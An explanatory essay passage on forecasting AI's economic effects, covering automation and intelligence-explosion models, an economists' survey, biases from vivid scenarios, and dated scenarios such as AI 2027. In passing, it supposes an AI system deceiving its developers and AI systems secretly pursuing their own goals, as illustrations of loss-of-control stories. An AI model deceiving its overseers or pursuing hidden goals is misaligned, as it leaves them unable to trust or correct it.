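The Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti apply this reasoning to the whole economy. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat production as a set of tasks with an elasticity below 1, so that every task is essential and the scarcest ones hold back the rest. They call these scarce tasks weak links. They then ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some of the tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks now account for a share q of GDP, output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − q))^(σ/(1 − σ)). Jones and Tonetti try this on software, at about 2% of American GDP, and on all cognitive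 work, which they put at a third:

| Elasticity | Gain in GDP from infinite software | Gain in GDP from infinite cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | No limit | No limit |

With their preferred elasticity of 0.3, output rises by less than 1% for software and a little under 20% for cognitive work. These are one-time gains. The calculation assumes that displaced programmers and analysts stay idle. Output would rise further if they moved into the tasks that machines can't do.

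### Two estimates from the same data

The two most important inputs to AI research are researchers and the computing power they use for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between them from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that decade, computing power became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies responded by buying much more of it per employee, that suggests they can replace one input with the other. This method gives an elasticity of 2.58.

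But larger models may need larger experiments, so Whitfill and Wu tried a second version, in which the input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its biggest models. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. The estimated elasticity was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. At an elasticity of zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

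Under the equal-weights formula, multiplying research labour by a hundred while holding the other input fixed raises research output about 35-fold if the elasticity is 2.58, and not at all if it is zero. This uncertainty is structural because the two versions behind these results define the second input differently, and more precise wage data would not show which definition is right.

Whitfill and Wu also had little data, with only 27 observations, one per company per year. Lacking better data, they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, a ratio that a news outlet had reported for OpenAI in 2024. They warn that this assumption could badly distort the second estimate, since it implies that the number of large experiments never changed.

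### When AI speeds up AI research

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion assumed that better designers would keep producing better designs at an increasing rate. Economists who study research can examine this assumption by comparing how quickly new ideas become harder to find with how quickly the research workforce grows. If AI does the research, each improvement in AI software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers. Chan and colleagues, including staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, estimate that once AI reaches expert level, a single leading developer's chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now.

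The balance depends on a quantity called the returns to research effort, or r. If doubling research effort eventually doubles the efficiency of AI software, r is 1. If it quadruples efficiency, r is 2. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* sets out the standard model:

growth rate of A = θ × E^λ ÷ A^β

A is software efficiency, E is research effort and θ is a constant. A larger λ means extra researchers add more at any moment, and a larger β means ideas get harder to find more quickly. The returns parameter r is λ/β. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, E rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes a constant times A^(λ − β). If λ is larger than β, r is above 1 and each gain in efficiency makes the next one come sooner. If r is below 1, progress continues but keeps slowing.

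Epoch AI, a research group, has its best data on Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers record how much each update improves play and how many tests they ran. Epoch AI converted the improvements into equivalent computing time and estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could well be 1. Its median estimates were above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and two kinds of problem-solving software, but each relies on a single average growth rate. For the American economy as a whole, r is only about 0.25 to 0.32.

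Later estimates are higher. Chan and colleagues cite Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's central values of 1.2 to 1.9 for three fields of AI. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill explain how fragile such numbers are. They measured research effort by counting published papers, which misses ideas from neighbouring fields. As a check, they also calculated r for OpenAI by dividing the growth of software efficiency by the growth of research inputs. Efficiency grew at a continuous rate of about 1.1 a year, spending on computing power at 1.3 and staff at 0.85. Giving computing power two-thirds of the weight, r is 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85), or 0.96.

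The table shows what these values imply if the first doubling of software efficiency after full automation takes twelve months. Here λ is 1, so doubling the number of researchers exactly doubles the pace of research at any given moment.

| Estimate | r | Months for second doubling | Months for fifth | Months for tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 0.83 | 14 | 21 | 43 |
| OpenAI's staff and computing | 0.96 | 12 | 13 | 16 |
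| AI fields, low end | 1.2 | 11 | 8 | 4 |
| AI fields, high end | 1.9 | 9 | 3 | 0.6 |

Over the second doubling the four cases are hard to tell apart, but by the tenth the slowest takes about seventy times as long as the fastest. A forecaster watching early progress would have little warning of which case applied. (The twelve months are arbitrary, and a faster start would shorten every entry in proportion.)

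All of this assumes that research needs only researchers. If it also needs computing power for experiments, the elasticity matters again. With an elasticity of 1 and two-thirds of research spending going to computing power, Ho and Whitfill cut r to a third, which lowers its range from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6. With an elasticity below 1, the fixed supply of experiments ends the acceleration whatever r is. Whitfill and Wu note an exception if each discovery makes the next easier, but they find that implausible because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion. The original r applies only if the elasticity is above 1. So even someone who is sure that r is 1.9 must choose between the elasticity estimates of 2.58 and zero to say whether progress would accelerate.

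Researchers read this evidence differently. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, written for Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) conclude that feedback could overcome diminishing returns and significantly accelerate progress. Epoch AI gives most weight to the evidence from Stockfish and does not think its data are strong evidence for an explosion driven by software alone. Chan and colleagues calculate that, if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and no other bottleneck appeared, AI progress would become ten times faster within about eighteen months of full automation.

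That condition is hard to meet because a large training run can take three months or more. At the tenfold pace, more than two years' worth of progress would have to happen before one run finished. Chan and colleagues suggest that developers could keep improving a model after its main training, or find ways to train with less computation, but say it is unclear how far this can go. They judge that by September 2026 automation had not raised productivity enough for an explosion, though newer systems were probably getting close.

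Experiments could narrow the range. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they discover. They also want to know how often methods that work on small models still work on large ones. If the methods usually do, developers can test ideas with little compute, and the elasticity is likely to be higher.

### Explosive growth or weak links

Faster AI research would not automatically mean faster economic growth. The case for explosive growth adds a second feedback loop. In an ordinary economy, investment can add machines much faster than it can add workers. If AI and robots can do everyone's work, investment adds workers too, and they produce more ideas and more output to invest. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed these arguments and put the odds of explosive growth by 2100 at about 50% if AI that can broadly replace human labour is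 developed, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). An often-discussed figure for such growth is around 30% a year, from a 2021 report by Tom Davidson. At that rate the economy doubles in under three years, compared with 28 years at 2.5%.

Jones and Tonetti accept this mechanism. In their model, automation produces more ideas and the ideas lead to more automation. But they expect it to work more slowly, because people improve slowly at the tasks that machines haven't taken over, and those tasks hold everything else back. They estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth since then would not have happened, and that better machines for the tasks already automated would have added little.

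In the slower of the model's two projections, machines keep improving relative to workers at the rate they have in American business since 1950, and economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In the faster projection, every industry automates the way the computer industry has. Growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so that result mainly shows where the model stops being useful.

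Whether growth explodes in the model depends on a quantity Φ, which Jones and Tonetti approximate as

Φ ≈ (0.5% + x ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ 3%

The 0.5% is the assumed rate at which people improve each year, 3% is the economy's growth rate, and x is how fast the share of tasks that people do is shrinking. If Φ is above 1, growth eventually explodes. With the elasticity σ at 0.3, an x of 1.7% a year gives a Φ of about 1, and an x of 4% gives about 2. The full model gives 0.95 for the slower case, just under the threshold. But raising σ to 0.5, a modest change in a parameter that economists dispute, would bring the formula's result for the slower case to 1.3, enough for growth to explode.

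The measurement of x is also weak, and Jones and Tonetti themselves call it heroic. They asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far each was automated in different years. If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, the estimated advantage of machines over workers in American business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. They warn in their March 2026 draft that the numbers may change. That draft shows growth of 9.6% in 2040 in the faster scenario, whereas Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a critical blog post, quotes 13% from another version of the paper.

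Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because automation will come sooner than Jones assumes. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) traces most of the wider disagreement to how seriously economists take weak links. These explanations are compatible because a weak link holds back growth only until a machine can do that task. The dispute is therefore largely about how long the last tasks will need people. In Jones and Tonetti's slower version, it makes almost no difference for 75 years whether machines eventually take over every task or 3% of tasks always need people. In the faster version, incomes explode by 2060 only if machines eventually take over every task.

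Weak links that slow economic growth do not slow harm in the same way. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that breaking one link can disable a whole chain. An AI that is superhuman only at software could help someone attack the financial system long before it could raise national income by much.

### What economists and forecasters expect

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked people to forecast the American economy, first unconditionally and then assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 401 members of the public and 38 superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, matches their cost and reliability, and can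 finish years of research in months or days. The scenarios describe only what AI can do, so respondents had to judge how widely people would use it.

The median forecasts for annual GDP growth were:

| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, if rapid | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
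| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

No group's median came close to 30%, even under rapid progress. The economists most often explained this by saying that people take decades to make full use of a new technology, as they did with electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, ageing populations and trade wars. Under their rapid forecast, the economy would still be 25% larger in 2050 than under their overall forecast. They expected 55% of adults to be working or looking for work by then, down from 62%, and attributed roughly half of that fall, about ten million jobs, to AI.

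The ranges around the medians are wide. Under rapid progress, the typical economist gave a 10% chance that growth in 2045–2049 would be below 1% and a 10% chance that it would be above 7%.

Karger and colleagues then asked where the spread in the forecasts came from. They divided the total variance of the economists' forecasts for 2025–2029 growth into four parts:

- 78.7% was each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a given scenario.
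- 16.1% was disagreement between economists about growth within the same scenario.
- 4.9% was each economist's uncertainty about which scenario would happen.
- 0.3% was disagreement between economists about how capable AI would become.

Nearly all the disagreement between economists was about what capable AI would do to the economy, rather than how capable it would be. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued the opposite in 2025. Forecasts from a separate panel in February 2026 fit the new result, because that panel thought rapid progress was more likely but forecast much the same growth.

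The 0.3% is so low partly because the economists expected only modest growth even with rapid progress. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a chance of 20% or more, and another quarter gave it less than 7%. But they expected it to add only about 0.9 percentage points to growth, so the gap between those probabilities changes the overall forecast by about 0.1 points. If they had expected rapid progress to bring 30% growth, the same gap would have changed the forecast by more than 3.5 points, and disagreement about capability would have looked much more important. The result may therefore not hold for people who take explosive growth seriously.

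The scenarios also don't fully separate disagreements about AI from disagreements about economics. The rapid scenario has no upper limit, so one economist could imagine AI just past the threshold while another imagined something far beyond it, and the analysis would count any resulting difference in their forecasts as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues think this had a limited effect, since respondents' written explanations described broadly similar kinds of AI. They also suspect that some respondents stayed close to past growth rates because the survey displayed them prominently. Only 147 of the 4,866 experts they invited finished the survey, which took about eight hours.

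### What the economic data show

American GDP grew by about 2.4% a year from 2021 to 2025, close to what the economists forecast for the rest of the decade. Jones and Tonetti's faster version starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, so its timing was wrong, but the whole economy could still start to automate at that speed later.

The evidence on jobs is mixed. An American study by Erik Brynjolfsson and co-authors, summarised by Karger and colleagues, found that after generative AI spread, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to other workers. Danish researchers found a similar decline, but it was unrelated to whether a worker's employer had adopted AI, so something else may have caused it. Another study found little change in the overall mix of occupations. In the American industries most exposed to AI, employment has lagged since late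 2022 but wages have not fallen. These studies run to early 2026, and Karger and colleagues conclude that any effect on the whole economy was still hard to separate from ordinary fluctuations.

Later in 2026, the commentator Richard Hanania accepted that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI were right, and found it all the more puzzling that large gains in growth and large job losses had not followed. He gave no figures, and the calculations above make this less puzzling. With an elasticity of 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise GDP once, by 2%. Spread over five years, that would add 0.4 percentage points a year to growth, which would be easy to miss because growth normally varies by more than that. People who expect explosive growth expect most of it after AI can do nearly every task, so slow growth in 2026 is only weak evidence against their view.

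Forecasts for 2030 differ enough that the outcome could show which are more accurate. Amodei suggested in 2025 that AI could push American unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years. The economists in the survey expected 6%, even when they assumed rapid progress.

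## How science fiction and vivid scenarios affect estimates

The economists in the survey had to imagine AI that finishes years of research in days. Many people have seen something like that in a film. Some will find it easier to believe because they can picture it, and others will dismiss it because it sounds like fiction. Either reaction may change their estimates even though they have learned nothing new about AI.

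### How detail raises an estimate

Two events can't be more likely to happen together than either one is to happen at all. In 1983 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published a series of experiments in which people regularly broke this rule. In the best-known one, 142 students read about Linda, an outspoken and very bright 31-year-old who studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They then chose whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, 85% chose the second option. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

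Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people judged each statement by how well it resembled Linda. Mentioning feminism improves the resemblance but reduces the number of women who fit the statement.

They found the same pattern in forecasts. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, and earlier that year they had questioned 245 students. Each person saw either an outcome alone or the same outcome with a possible cause. The average (geometric mean) estimates for 1983 were:

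| Outcome | Who judged it | Outcome alone | Cause added | With the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | Forecasters | 0.14% | Russia invades Poland | 0.47% |
| American oil consumption falls by 30% | Forecasters | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically | 0.36% |
| A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | Students | 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes it | 3.1% |

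The forecasters thought a diplomatic break that followed an invasion was more than three times as likely as a diplomatic break for any reason.

Adding a motive can also make a scenario seem more likely. Tversky and Kahneman described a businessman with a smuggling conviction who was under police investigation, and asked students to rank what the police might conclude by likelihood. 23% ranked "he killed an employee" above "he is a drug addict", but 50% did when the statement added that he killed the employee to stop him talking to the police. A scenario in which an AI system deceives its developers may likewise be more convincing when it includes a reason for the deception, even though the system could also deceive them for other reasons.

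*Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy* disputes the conclusion that people in such experiments reason badly. The experimenters may know things about Linda that the participants don't, so participants can reasonably learn from what the experimenters choose to mention. A similar defence works fairly well for the Istanbul forecasters. Those who read about Poland learned of a route to a diplomatic break, and the others may have estimated too low because they hadn't thought of it. The defence is weaker when people see both statements together. Tversky and Kahneman changed the first statement to say that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was active in the feminist movement, and 57% of participants still rated the narrower statement as more likely.

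Training and wording can both reduce the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. On one version of the Linda problem, 82% of undergraduates made this mistake, compared with 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses. Asking for counts of people helped even more. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second group is part of the first, but 65% of the students gave it the higher percentage. When the question was about how many men out of 100, only 25% made the mistake, and when students also had to estimate the number of men over 55 first, 11% did. A forecaster can do the same by imagining 100 futures in which AGI exists by 2035, then estimating in how many of them unemployment passes 10%,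 and in how many of those a government falls as a result.

Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce mistakes, so the 85% doesn't show how often people make them in ordinary life.

### What imagining an event does

People may also think an event more likely because they have imagined it. Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 students to imagine Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning rated his chances higher than the others did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that was a recent champion. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but they did not predict a different win-loss record. Asking students to explain the event as well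 as imagine it had no further effect. Carroll concluded that people judge an event's likelihood partly by how easily they can bring it to mind.

*Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012, a reprint of work from the 1980s) describes how imagining an event can also affect behaviour. Homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe. Imagining an illness could make people think they were more or less likely to catch it, depending on how easy it was to picture.

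That second result matters for AI because some possible outcomes are much easier to picture than others. A robot army is easier to picture than a slow transfer of decisions from people to software, which has no villain and no specific date. *From probability to plausibility in climate-risk scenarios* makes a similar point about the climate, that people can construct futures that follow a familiar sequence more easily than unprecedented ones with sudden changes. Asking people to imagine an unfamiliar AI outcome could therefore lower their estimates of its likelihood.

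Repetition may add to the effect. In *Repetition-Related Reductions in Neural Activity during Emotional Simulations of Future Events*, 22 participants rated future events as more plausible if they had imagined them more often, with an average rating of 2.93 against 2.60. The difference is small, but someone who spends a year writing a scenario will imagine it far more often than the participants imagined any event.

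*Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), a review, proposes a common cause for the effects of imagining an outcome and explaining it. In both cases, people temporarily assume the outcome is true and look at how well it accounts for the evidence, while neglecting the alternatives. If that is right, imagining the opposite outcome with equal care before giving a number should help forecasters. The experiments on these effects were about elections, football and illness, so they suggest which way a vivid AI scenario might push an estimate but not how far.

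### Ten likely steps

Suppose a scenario has ten steps, each 80% likely and independent of the others. The probability that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7%. A reader who checks the steps one at a time will think each of them likely, and may then feel that the whole story is likely too. Two more such steps would lower the probability to 6.9%, even if they made the story easier to follow. *Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, asks readers how many details their favourite futurist adds to each prediction.

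The steps in a real scenario are rarely independent. If the first step is 80% likely and its success makes each of the other nine 95% likely, the whole sequence is about 50% likely (0.8 × 0.95⁹). People can also make an outcome look unlikely by dividing it into many steps and underestimating each one, an error called the multiple-stage fallacy.

A scenario like *AI 2027* contains far more than ten claims, so at least one is almost certain to be wrong. An error matters if the scenario's main outcome depends on the claim that is wrong. If a different company builds AGI first than the one in the story, the rest of the story may be no less likely.

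### Treating a film as a precedent

In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky (2007) complained that more than half the time he tried to introduce the subject of advanced AI, people brought up *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He wrote that they treated these stories as historical cases, as if a very smart AI had already led to nuclear war on some planet similar to Earth, even though they didn't believe the stories were prophecies.

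Yudkowsky's main objection to basing forecasts on fiction is that a story has to follow a single path. He illustrates this with a parody in which the hero boards an alien ship carrying a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20% probability and a black discus with 45%. Nobody could enjoy such a story, but a forecast has to keep several possibilities open in this way. Writers also choose the path for its entertainment value. Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom as saying that humanity suddenly going extinct would make a dull film, though it may be much more probable than heroes defeating an army of robots.

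He also objects to opening a discussion with a scenario from fiction, such as whether AI will keep people in capsules as in *The Matrix*. He measures evidence in bits, where each bit doubles the odds of a claim. A very detailed claim might start with odds of one to 2¹⁰⁰. It then takes 98 bits of evidence to raise the odds to one to four, but only six more to raise them to sixteen to one, or about 94%. Nearly all the evidence is needed to find a claim that deserves attention, and someone who starts with the *Matrix* scenario has skipped that step and gone straight to the last few bits.

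Yudkowsky admits to making the mistake himself. In a discussion of the intelligence explosion, someone said that Vinge didn't seem to expect much from connecting brains to computers, because Tunç Blumenthal, the most advanced traveller in Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime*, wasn't very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Blumenthal had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was arguing about the abilities of a fictional character. The novel might offer a weak clue to what Vinge expected, since an author's choices may reflect a forecast or only the needs of the plot, but it contained no observations of people whose brains were connected to computers.

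### Dismissing a claim because it sounds like a film

If a film isn't evidence that something will happen, it isn't evidence that it won't. The rule for updating odds shows why:

new odds = old odds × (chance that writers depict the event if it will happen ÷ chance that they depict it if it won't)

A scenario's resemblance to science fiction should change its estimated odds only if futures that come true are noticeably more or less likely to appear in fiction than futures that don't. Writers mostly choose subjects that make good stories, and they have written about video calls as well as time machines, so the two likelihoods are about the same. Someone who put the odds of an AI disaster at one to nine before a colleague mentioned *The Terminator* should put them at about the same level afterwards.

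A scenario's resemblance to science fiction can show that some of its details need checking. If a scenario has AI fighting people with humanoid robots, the robots may be there because they appear in films. A forecaster can remove them and see whether the argument still works. It would if, for example, the danger depends only on the AI gaining control of computer networks.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, shows how a familiar plot can lead people to overestimate or underestimate AI. It attracted wide attention in January 2026 because more than a million agents seemed to be talking among themselves. Sarma and colleagues report that security researchers then found exposed databases and discovered that people had directed most of the activity. The episode did not prove that an independent machine society existed, but it did not show that capable agents were fiction either. Sarma and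 colleagues cite it as a sign both of how fast agents were improving and of how easily discussion can get ahead of the evidence.

### How an "if" becomes a "then"

In *If and Then* (2007), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann criticised another way that speculation turns into belief, this time in debates about nanotechnology and human enhancement. In the arguments he describes, someone suggests that a technology might be possible, then claims that one of its consequences needs attention now. People end up discussing the consequence as if the technology were certain to arrive.

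His clearest example is about ageing. He accepts that if people could ever conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding immortality was like murder. But he thinks some advocates skip the question of whether the research is likely to succeed, and treat anyone who doubts that it can deliver immortality within a relevant period as complicit in murder.

Extrapolation can also hide the "if" in a forecast. Nordmann quotes draft minutes from a workshop on devices that let paralysed patients spell words by concentrating. Patients could send 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or about five letters, four years later. According to the minutes, the devices might match natural speech by 2020, assuming a similar rate of progress. But "a similar rate" allows very different dates. Speech at 150 words a minute is about 6,000 bits a minute, at five letters per word and the same eight bits per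 letter. If the speed rises by 9.5 bits a minute every year, as it did on average from 2002 to 2006, patients will reach 6,000 in about 2630. If it multiplies by 20 every four years, which fits the data equally well, they would have reached it in about 2013.

Nordmann's deeper objection is to the form of the forecast. He argues that operating a spelling device is a different activity from transmitting a thought, and that no existing trend leads from one to the other. In the terms used for AI models, this uncertainty is structural, so a better estimate of the growth rate wouldn't reduce it.

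He contrasts these arguments with the response to global warming, in which people first checked whether the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it. They didn't start with the ethics of living in an underwater world. He also distinguishes what the laws of nature permit from what people can actually build, and thinks many people ignore this difference when they make predictions about nanotechnology.

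The paper also criticises a claim about AI. Bostrom had written that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI made a big assumption that could well be false, so it was important to consider the alternative. Nordmann called the prospect incredible and accused him of treating uncertainty as if it made both possibilities equally likely. This is partly unfair, because Bostrom asked people to consider a possibility and gave no probability. His point also looks stronger now, since the 2023 survey of AI researchers put the median date for human-level AI before 2050. An outcome that Nordmann thought a distraction had become an ordinary expert forecast within sixteen years.

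But Bostrom's reasoning, as Nordmann quotes it, would have applied equally well to many other technologies. Nobody had proved in 2007 that molecular manufacturing wouldn't soon bring global abundance, another prospect on Nordmann's list, and it still hasn't done so. Nordmann was right to ask for evidence about present research, because people needed it to decide which possibilities deserved attention.

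### Why speculate at all

Nordmann argues that ethical concern is scarce and is wasted on remote possibilities. One reply is that the attention a possibility deserves depends on the stakes as well as the odds. A 1% chance of losing $1 trillion has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $10 billion, which few governments would ignore. But anyone can invent a catastrophe large enough to justify attention at any probability above zero, so the probability needs support from something other than the story.

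Another reply is that a single story's low probability reveals little about the kind of outcome it illustrates. Suppose there are twenty different ways in which people could lose control of an advanced AI system, each with a 3% chance and independent of the others. Any one of the stories is very unlikely, but the chance that at least one comes true is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%. Someone who refutes the stories individually may miss this. On the other hand, the twenty stories might all need the same thing, such as AI systems that secretly pursue their own goals. If that has a 10% chance, the total can't exceed 10% however many stories anyone writes. (The probabilities are invented.)

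A forecaster who refuses to speculate also has little to go on except past trends, which don't include events that have never happened. Fifty years of slow progress on 3-SAT contained no sign that an AI system would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. A story about a machine that solved problems people thought impossible would at least have raised the possibility, though it would have given no reason to choose that problem or month.

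Sarma and colleagues recommend using AGI forecasts much as defence planners use scenarios. Planners prepare for an attack like that of 11 September 2001, or a conflict over Taiwan, without first agreeing on how likely it is. They choose contingencies that are plausible, serious and demanding, which can be useful to plan for even if nobody thinks them the most likely. Sarma and colleagues also warn against basing plans on comfortable futures that merely seem probable, and they want monitoring that can detect sudden changes as well as follow trends.

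Armin Grunwald, writing about the same debate over nanotechnology, accepts speculation about future technology if its authors make clear what kind of knowledge it rests on. He would call such speculation exploratory philosophy, not applied ethics. A writer of AI scenarios could meet his condition by marking which claims come from measurements, which extend a trend and which are guesses.

### How well science fiction writers have predicted

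A common objection to forecasts of advanced AI is that people have predicted distant technology badly in the past. Holden Karnofsky, of Open Philanthropy, wanted to test this on people he hadn't chosen for their successes, so in 2022 the consultancy Arb Research scored predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein for him. All three had thought a lot about technology, but they were famous for entertaining fiction, not accurate forecasts.

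Asimov got about half of his predictions right and Clarke did about as well, while Heinlein got closer to 35%. Many of the predictions looked thirty years ahead or more. Karnofsky thought Asimov's successes were the most impressive and concluded that the overall record was fine. He added that today's AI forecasters work much harder, with surveys of hundreds of researchers, reports that take thousands of hours, and practice in matching their stated confidence to how often they are right. That should help, but few of their long-range forecasts can be scored yet.

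The scores are based on predictions the three writers made in earnest, so they measure those writers' judgment, not the accuracy of science fiction. They are also hard to interpret without knowing how likely each prediction seemed at the time. Getting half right is very good if informed people gave each prediction a 10% chance, but very bad if they gave each a 90% chance.

Dan Luu, a software engineer and blogger, was much harsher. He reviewed predictions that were old enough to check, made by futurists on Wikipedia's list of well-known ones. Futurists with one "big idea" generally did poorly, whether or not the idea was correct. His examples of such ideas include environmental doom, near-infinite wealth, and the supreme importance of Moore's law, the steady rise in the number of components on a chip. Poor predictors also rarely examined their past errors, and promoted new predictions by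 citing a few old ones that had been right or sounded vaguely right. Luu thinks this record counts against present-day attempts to predict humanity's distant future.

The two reviews disagree partly because they looked at different people, but probably more because they graded predictions differently. Suppose a futurist makes twenty predictions, of which eight are clearly right, six are clearly wrong and six are arguable, such as a claim that homes will have "robot servants" by 2000. A generous judge will score the futurist at 70% and a strict one at 40%. Both reviews give AI forecasters reason to distrust anyone who explains everything by one idea, including the idea that AI will change everything.

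### Questions to ask of a vivid scenario

- What did you think the probability was before you read it? If it has risen, try to name the fact or the route to the outcome that you hadn't known about. If you can't, you may only be finding the outcome easier to picture.
- Which details does the outcome need? Take out the names, motives and battles, and estimate the probability again. It should go up or stay the same.
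- How likely is each step if the earlier ones have happened, and what do you get when you multiply them?
- What other routes lead to the same outcome, and do they all depend on one condition?
- Which constraints does the story remove, and what evidence is there today that AI could remove them by the date given?
- Could you write an equally detailed story in which the opposite happens?
- Would you believe the claim more, or less, if you had found it in a table in a government report?
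- What could happen in the next year or two that would count against it?

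## Writing a scenario that events can check

Events can prove a scenario wrong only if its writer states what should happen and by when. "AI will transform business" fits almost any future, but "the leading AI company will have annual revenue of $18 billion by the end of 2025" can be checked on a known date. With enough dated claims like that, readers can start judging a scenario years before its final events are due.

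Writers can turn a scenario into a forecast in five steps:

1. State the assumptions. If a story assumes that governments leave AI companies alone, a new law could slow progress without showing that the writer misjudged the technology.
2. Attach dates and quantities, and name the source that will settle each one.
3. Say how likely the path is. It may be the most likely single path, a median, or something faster than the writer really expects.
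4. Grade the predictions on a fixed schedule, including the embarrassing ones.
5. Speed up or slow down the rest of the story to match, or abandon it if events have gone in another direction.

### An early attempt

*What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, August 2021) is an imagined history written more than a year before ChatGPT was released. Kokotajlo wrote 2022 first, assumed it was true, then wrote 2023 as what would follow, and continued this way to 2026. He argued that most writers choose an ending and arrange the story to reach it, whereas reality runs from past to future.

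Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, went through the essay year by year with Collier (2026) for *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He had correctly predicted that excitement about AI would build through 2023 and that revenue that year would cover training costs of more than $100 million. For 2025 he had predicted that developers would care less about making models bigger and more about running them for longer in "bureaucracies", groups of AIs that call on one another and check one another's work. That is close to how many AI agents now operate. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had made his predictions by asking what the existing technology made possible next, and that he had been rather lucky with the exact years.

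Some predictions failed. *What 2026 looks like* predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and that AI would beat people at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2025. As *Introducing AI 2027* points out, both happened in late 2022. Kokotajlo expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024, but it got worse because companies opened new factories late. He also expected AI propaganda to split the internet into separate systems for rival political groups, and it didn't. Because some events came early and others didn't happen as expected, speeding up or slowing down the whole scenario would not have corrected all the errors.

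Other predictions were hard to grade. Kokotajlo said his predictions about chip factories weren't quantitative enough to tell how wrong they were. He thought he had probably been wrong about propaganda, but he couldn't rule out an effect as large as he had predicted, because people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results. His prediction that a mostly AI-written post would score over 100 points on the forum LessWrong is much easier to check, and neither he nor Collier could remember such a post.

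### What *AI 2027* predicted, and how confidently

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) used the same method in *AI 2027*, with many more numbers. They started from the present and repeatedly asked what would happen next, scrapping the whole draft and starting over several times. The story follows a fictional company, OpenBrain. In early 2026, OpenBrain's AI speeds up the company's progress on algorithms by 50%. In mid-2026 the Chinese government begins to merge the country's AI projects, and in February 2027 Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's best model. A month later OpenBrain has an AI that codes better than any person, and runs 200,000 copies of it. Superintelligence follows by the end of 2027.

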